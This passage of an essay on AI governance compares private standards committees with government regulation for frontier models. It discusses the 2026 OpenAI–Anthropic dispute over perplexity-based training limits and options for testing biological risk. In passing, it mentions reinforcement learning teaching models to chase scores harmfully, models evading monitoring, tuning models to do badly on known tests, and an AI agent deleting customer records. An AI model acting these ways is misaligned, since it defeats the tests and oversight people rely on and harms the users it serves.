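Private-sector salaries for new AI PhDs can reach $800,000, according to a report that Mueller and Yoo cite, and governments can hardly compete. Knowledge of one use of AI also carries over poorly to another, so a regulator would need different specialists for cars, hospitals and banks. The people who build and use these systems see the failures first and learn which remedies work.

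This is a good argument about the many firms that use AI, but a weaker one about frontier models. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviews a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, she points out that governments turn to private assessors when there is too much to inspect, and she counts roughly five frontier developers. With so few, government assessors might be quicker to set up and more independent than private ones. The government also has classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear weapons that companies lack.

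But it would need access to the models, the developers' testing methods and staff who have worked at a frontier company. A draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for the federal centre that tests frontier models. On that budget, Khan expects scarce experts and secure computing facilities to be harder to pay for than the computation for the tests.

Industry's knowledge does not automatically reach a committee, either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted key evidence to avoid helping other AI developers. An engineer on an open committee with competitors would have at least as much reason to withhold information. A committee can also reject a measure it knows works, as UL's did with the saw brake.

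### Whether open procedures restrain companies

Mueller and Yoo accept that large companies can afford full-time standards specialists and most charities can't. They reply that companies also influence regulators, and cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did. Companies disagree with each other, too. A firm that sells hospital software built on a frontier model might want strict tests of that model, because customers will blame the firm for failures. But it might side with the model's developer if the tests would make the model much more expensive.

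Mueller and Yoo suggest protecting weaker groups by requiring consensus within each group of stakeholders instead of across the whole committee. Civil society members could then block a draft they considered too weak, but developers could also block a stricter one. If both did, there would be no standard and developers could keep selling their models, so civil society members would be under more pressure to give in. A law that barred new models until the committee agreed would put more pressure on developers instead. The effect of the voting rule therefore depends on what happens when the committee fails to agree, and someone outside the committee has to decide that.

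Companies might also choose the most lenient standards body. Mueller and Yoo expect public anger and the threat of regulation to deter them. The rival generator standards are evidence against this, since more manufacturers followed the weaker one and no public backlash stopped them.

The threat of regulation has sometimes worked, including on generators, but an agency has to be able to carry it out. Mueller and Yoo count lower administrative costs as an advantage of private standards. But if those savings come from not hiring AI specialists, companies may doubt that the government could write the rule it threatens.

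### Whether committees adapt faster

Mueller and Yoo argue that regulation is slow because procedures are long and officials learn late about new technology. EU lawmakers had spent more than a year on a draft AI Act designed for single-purpose systems when ChatGPT appeared, and they had to rework it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Within months, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less computation.

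Unless amended, SB 1047's threshold would have missed most of the new models a leading developer released in 2026. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training (reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

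But standards committees can also be slow. EN 18286 took 38 months, and Simcoe found that commercial interests lengthened the work on Internet standards. Mueller and Yoo concede that standards bodies recreate many of the same delays to make their decisions legitimate, but argue that private bodies have more room to change their procedures. This argument compares existing regulators with standards bodies that might improve, which is close to the fallacy Mueller and Yoo warn against. They also criticize the existing bodies for the indirect participation at ISO and IEC and for the price of ISO/IEC 42001, which is 199 Swiss francs a copy.

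New standards bodies can form quickly. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and other early browser developers grew tired of slow debates at the Internet Engineering Task Force and set up their own consortium in the 1990s. The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could also start without an older body's habits. But governments can experiment too. The European Commission organised the process that produced the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in about nine months.

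### Whether standards cross borders

A law normally applies only in the country that passed it, while a company anywhere can follow a private standard. Mueller and Yoo argue that a common standard would save developers from building a different system for each market and would spread good practice to countries with few AI specialists. They accept that common laws might harmonise the rules more effectively, but they doubt that governments will agree on them, because global talks on privacy and data flows have repeatedly stalled.

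Governments also compete inside private standards bodies. Mueller and Yoo cite a Wall Street Journal report about a leadership election at 3GPP, which writes mobile phone standards. The report said delegates from other Chinese companies were expected to record proof that they had voted for Huawei's candidate. Mueller and Yoo suggest giving governments a formal advisory role so that they have less reason to work through companies.

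AI systems also depend less on common rules to work than the Internet does. A chatbot works equally well whether or not a foreign competitor follows the same safety standard, so a developer can ignore the standard without making its product less functional. If that developer's model helps someone make a pathogen, the harm may still spread to countries where every company complied. Rival countries might find it easier to share a method of measuring a dangerous ability than to agree on how much of it to allow.

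### What success with Internet protocols can show

Most of Mueller and Yoo's successful examples come from digital technology. In the late 1980s, ISO and many governments backed a set of network standards called OSI, which committees had planned in advance. The IETF preferred to approve designs that engineers had already shown to work, and its protocols were widely adopted instead. Mueller and Yoo conclude that standards should follow practical experience, and warn that a standard written too early may create "only the illusion of safety or security".

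That lesson is harder to apply to rare disasters. An engineer can find out in seconds whether two computers can exchange data, but a safeguard against a biological attack may look adequate for years because nobody has seriously tried to defeat it. Waiting for experience could mean waiting for an attack, as Mueller and Yoo acknowledge in discussing the appeal of writing safety standards early.

Their example of Wi-Fi shows the difference, because the standard succeeded at compatibility but failed at security. Many people had expected Bluetooth to become the main way to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it had better range and speed, which buyers could notice. Buyers could not easily notice that WEP, the encryption in the same standard, was weak, and they bought the equipment anyway.

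Companies also have less reason to follow a safety standard than a network protocol. Mueller and Yoo recognise that standards on bias may bring no immediate commercial benefit, and they rely on reputation, lawsuits and the threat of regulation to give companies a reason to comply. The boiler code is better evidence for private safety standards than the Internet is, but nearly every state made it law, so its success supports delegation more than it supports a purely voluntary system.

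### Whether there is something definite to specify

All these arguments depend on a committee knowing what to write, an assumption Mueller and Yoo barely defend. They describe AI standards as concrete measures that people can assess objectively. But when they argue against government performance targets, they say AI risks "often resist simple performance metrics", a difficulty that a committee would also face.

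Khan finds a similar gap in OpenAI's proposal, which doesn't define "severe risk" even though the term determines what companies must evaluate, when whistleblowers get protection and when developers are liable. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. OpenAI wants the government to develop the measures with the companies it will test. Khan warns that whoever writes the benchmark for self-improvement will decide what counts as dangerous, even if the law is neutral.

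Agreeing on terms can take years even in a more familiar field. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report serious cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Four years later, according to Khan, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

Committees could begin with easier subjects. Mueller and Yoo suggest a common format for disclosing a model's test results and known limitations, and a procedure for reporting flaws to its developer. Neither requires a way to measure how dangerous a model is. Khan likewise thinks published safety reports are the part of OpenAI's plan that Congress could set up most easily, because developers, California and the EU already have templates. These standards would help outsiders compare models, but would not specify when a company should withhold one.

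For several years, regulators could use the scale of a model's training as a fairly good substitute for measuring its danger. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that developers made models more capable mainly by training them on a larger scale. This required scarce computing power and energy, which governments could track, and researchers could roughly predict the resulting improvement. More efficient training and methods applied after the initial training have weakened the relationship between scale and capability.

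### The dispute over perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure. A language model reads a text token by token and assigns a probability to each possible next one. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity is:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

Perplexity is e^L, where L is log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower scores mean better predictions. Developers measure log-perplexity after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and also call it pretraining loss.

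Pachocki explicitly asked for an industry standard. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal that developers agree not to pass certain limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Pachocki expects a model to gain further transformative abilities when its log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

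Perplexity has an advantage over counting computation, because a more efficient training method improves the score even without more computing power. Pachocki also reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once log-perplexity fell to about 0.76. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that many things were improving at once, so lower perplexity may not have caused the jump. He also points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart.

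Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the chance to work on shared measures, but objected to using loss as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. The table uses figures from his reply, as reported by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index developed by the research group Epoch AI.

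| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure and that a limit on pretraining might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pursue high scores in harmful ways.

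Log-perplexity is also difficult to compare across companies because it depends on how each model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and for each, the negative logarithms of the token probabilities add up to 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second is low enough to reach Pachocki's warning range. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit.

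A committee could solve this problem by measuring prediction per byte of text instead of per token and choosing a common set of passages. Microsoft has tested one of its models on OpenAI's passages, using the same method of dividing text, and got 0.819. Somebody would still have to check the results. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, which outsiders can't verify.

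Even a perfect measurement would not provide a safe limit. The boiler code relates pressure to the strength of steel, but nobody has a comparable formula relating perplexity to the chance that people lose control of a model. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders endorsed perplexity on 30 November without saying where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

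The dispute partly supports Mueller and Yoo. Two companies published information they normally keep secret, and a competitor's scientist identified serious problems within two weeks. Few regulators could have done that. But the exchange took place between experts outside any standards body, and it left the industry without an agreed measure. Kaplan prefers a combination of capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors inside the companies, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. A committee would have to specify each of these and decide how to weigh them.

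### A committee on dangerous biology

Suppose an open committee has to write a rule for testing whether an AI model helps amateurs make a dangerous virus. The committee has 18 seats, and AI developers hold six.

A member judging a proposed test should know which laboratory steps amateurs fail at, how to get a model to perform at its best, and how to design an experiment. Few people know all three, and many of them work for the developers or the government. Members representing hospitals or the public would often have to rely on other people's explanations, but they would still be competent to vote on how much additional risk is acceptable, because that depends on values as well as biology.

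The committee could publish some of the method, including how many attempts a model gets, who grades its answers and whether testers turn off its safeguards. It could not safely publish the questions, because developers could train models to do badly on them, and a list of the steps where amateurs get stuck would help an amateur. ANSI's rules, however, require public notice of a draft and a written answer to every objector. If a biologist objected that the test omitted a crucial step, an honest answer could reveal why that step matters. The committee could leave the questions to a few members with security clearances, but the others would be voting on a test they hadn't seen.

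Even the public part of the method would affect how strict the rule was. Suppose the test is a trial in which volunteers practise on a harmless substitute, one group with the model and one without. Without the model 10% succeed, and with it 20% do. A trial with 200 people in each group has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With 50 in each group, the chance is a little under 30%. If the rule restricts a model only when the trial finds a significant difference, members who vote for the smaller trial are voting for a weaker rule, though they may present it as a way to save money.

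Developers would pay for the larger trial and lose sales while it ran. Biologists would also be worse off if the result led a developer to block legitimate questions. A large developer might still support an expensive test because a small competitor couldn't afford it. The people who would benefit most, those who might otherwise die in an epidemic, live all over the world, and few of them know that the committee exists.

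### Ways of dividing the work

Governments don't have to give all these decisions to the same body. The table separates four of them.

| Arrangement | Who sets acceptable risk | Who writes the tests | Who checks | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full delegation | Standards committee | Standards committee | The company or an auditor it hires | The company |
| Public limit, private test methods | Legislature or regulator | Standards committee | Regulator or approved laboratory | Regulator |
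| Government institute supplies drafts | Standards committee | Institute, then the committee | The company or an auditor it hires | The company |
| Mutual regulation | AI companies together | AI companies together | Their joint body or its auditors | The joint body, if members obey it |
| Insurance | Insurers | Insurers or their laboratories | Insurers' inspectors | Insurers, if cover is essential |
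| Amodei's outline | Government | Probably the government or licensed testers | Government or licensed testers, plus assessors inside companies | Government |

Full delegation needs the least public money and makes the most use of industry's knowledge. Companies could try several methods, and courts could hold them liable for carelessness. Its main weakness is that nobody outside the company could prevent a release, and damages paid after an epidemic would not undo it. A legislature could keep the power to stop a release and delegate everything else, but its regulator would then have to judge the committee's evidence.

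With a public limit, elected officials or their appointees would decide how much risk people must accept, as Congress did for formaldehyde in plywood. The committee could still weaken the limit through the test method. One remedy is to make the developer prove its model is safe enough, which would give it a reason to want a larger trial. In the virus example, suppose 10% of volunteers succeed both with and without the model. With 50 people in each group, the uncertainty is about 12 percentage points either way, so the developer can't rule out a ten-point increase. It could with 200 people in each group, because the uncertainty falls to about six points.

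A government institute that supplied drafts could save a committee much of the work and handle the sensitive questions securely. Committee members from industry would correct mistakes and might be more willing to use the result. Khan recommends that the public body publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over the text. She argues that if companies effectively wrote the tests, the government would be lending its credibility to the industry's preferences. Under the arrangement in the table, the committee could also weaken the institute's draft before approving it.

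AI companies that regulated each other could act quickly and inspect systems that outsiders rarely see. They also have a common interest, since one company's disaster could bring strict laws for all of them. But that interest may be weaker than the wish to release a model before a rival does. The companies could also agree on rules that suited them and burdened newcomers. The success of self-regulation depends largely on whether a company would accept an order to withhold a valuable model, and whether the others would expel it from the group if it refused.

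Insurers have a financial reason to find out whether a product is dangerous, and they paid for much of the early safety work on boilers and wiring. They could do the same for frequent, limited losses, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's records. They are less suited to rare catastrophes, because they have few past losses from which to calculate a price and can't lose more than they have. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the policy pays at most $10 billion, the insurer has a financial stake in only 1% of the harm. Insurance also can't stop a release unless the law or customers require cover.

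Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would give the government the most power. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes the outline for federal legislation that he published on 30 November 2026. Companies would have to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and the regulator could ban a release. Companies would also have to admit embedded assessors. The article's Ukrainian version, *OpenAI та Anthropic пропонують сповільнити розвиток ШІ* (2026), adds that he compares the assessors to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff, and that he wants legal limits on how fast AI can improve itself. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei intends these measures as a minimum and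 opposes a broad ban on state laws.

A regulator with these powers could stop a dangerous model before it did harm. It could also block a useful model by mistake or for political reasons, and small companies might struggle to pay for the required assessments. Private committees could still write some of the test methods if the law allowed it.

OpenAI's June proposal would also require the government to test the most capable models, but the testers could only recommend changes. If they missed a deadline because they had too few staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would protect companies from indefinite delay, but when the testers were busiest, more models could be released before testing was finished. Khan suggests giving the testers a limited extension instead.
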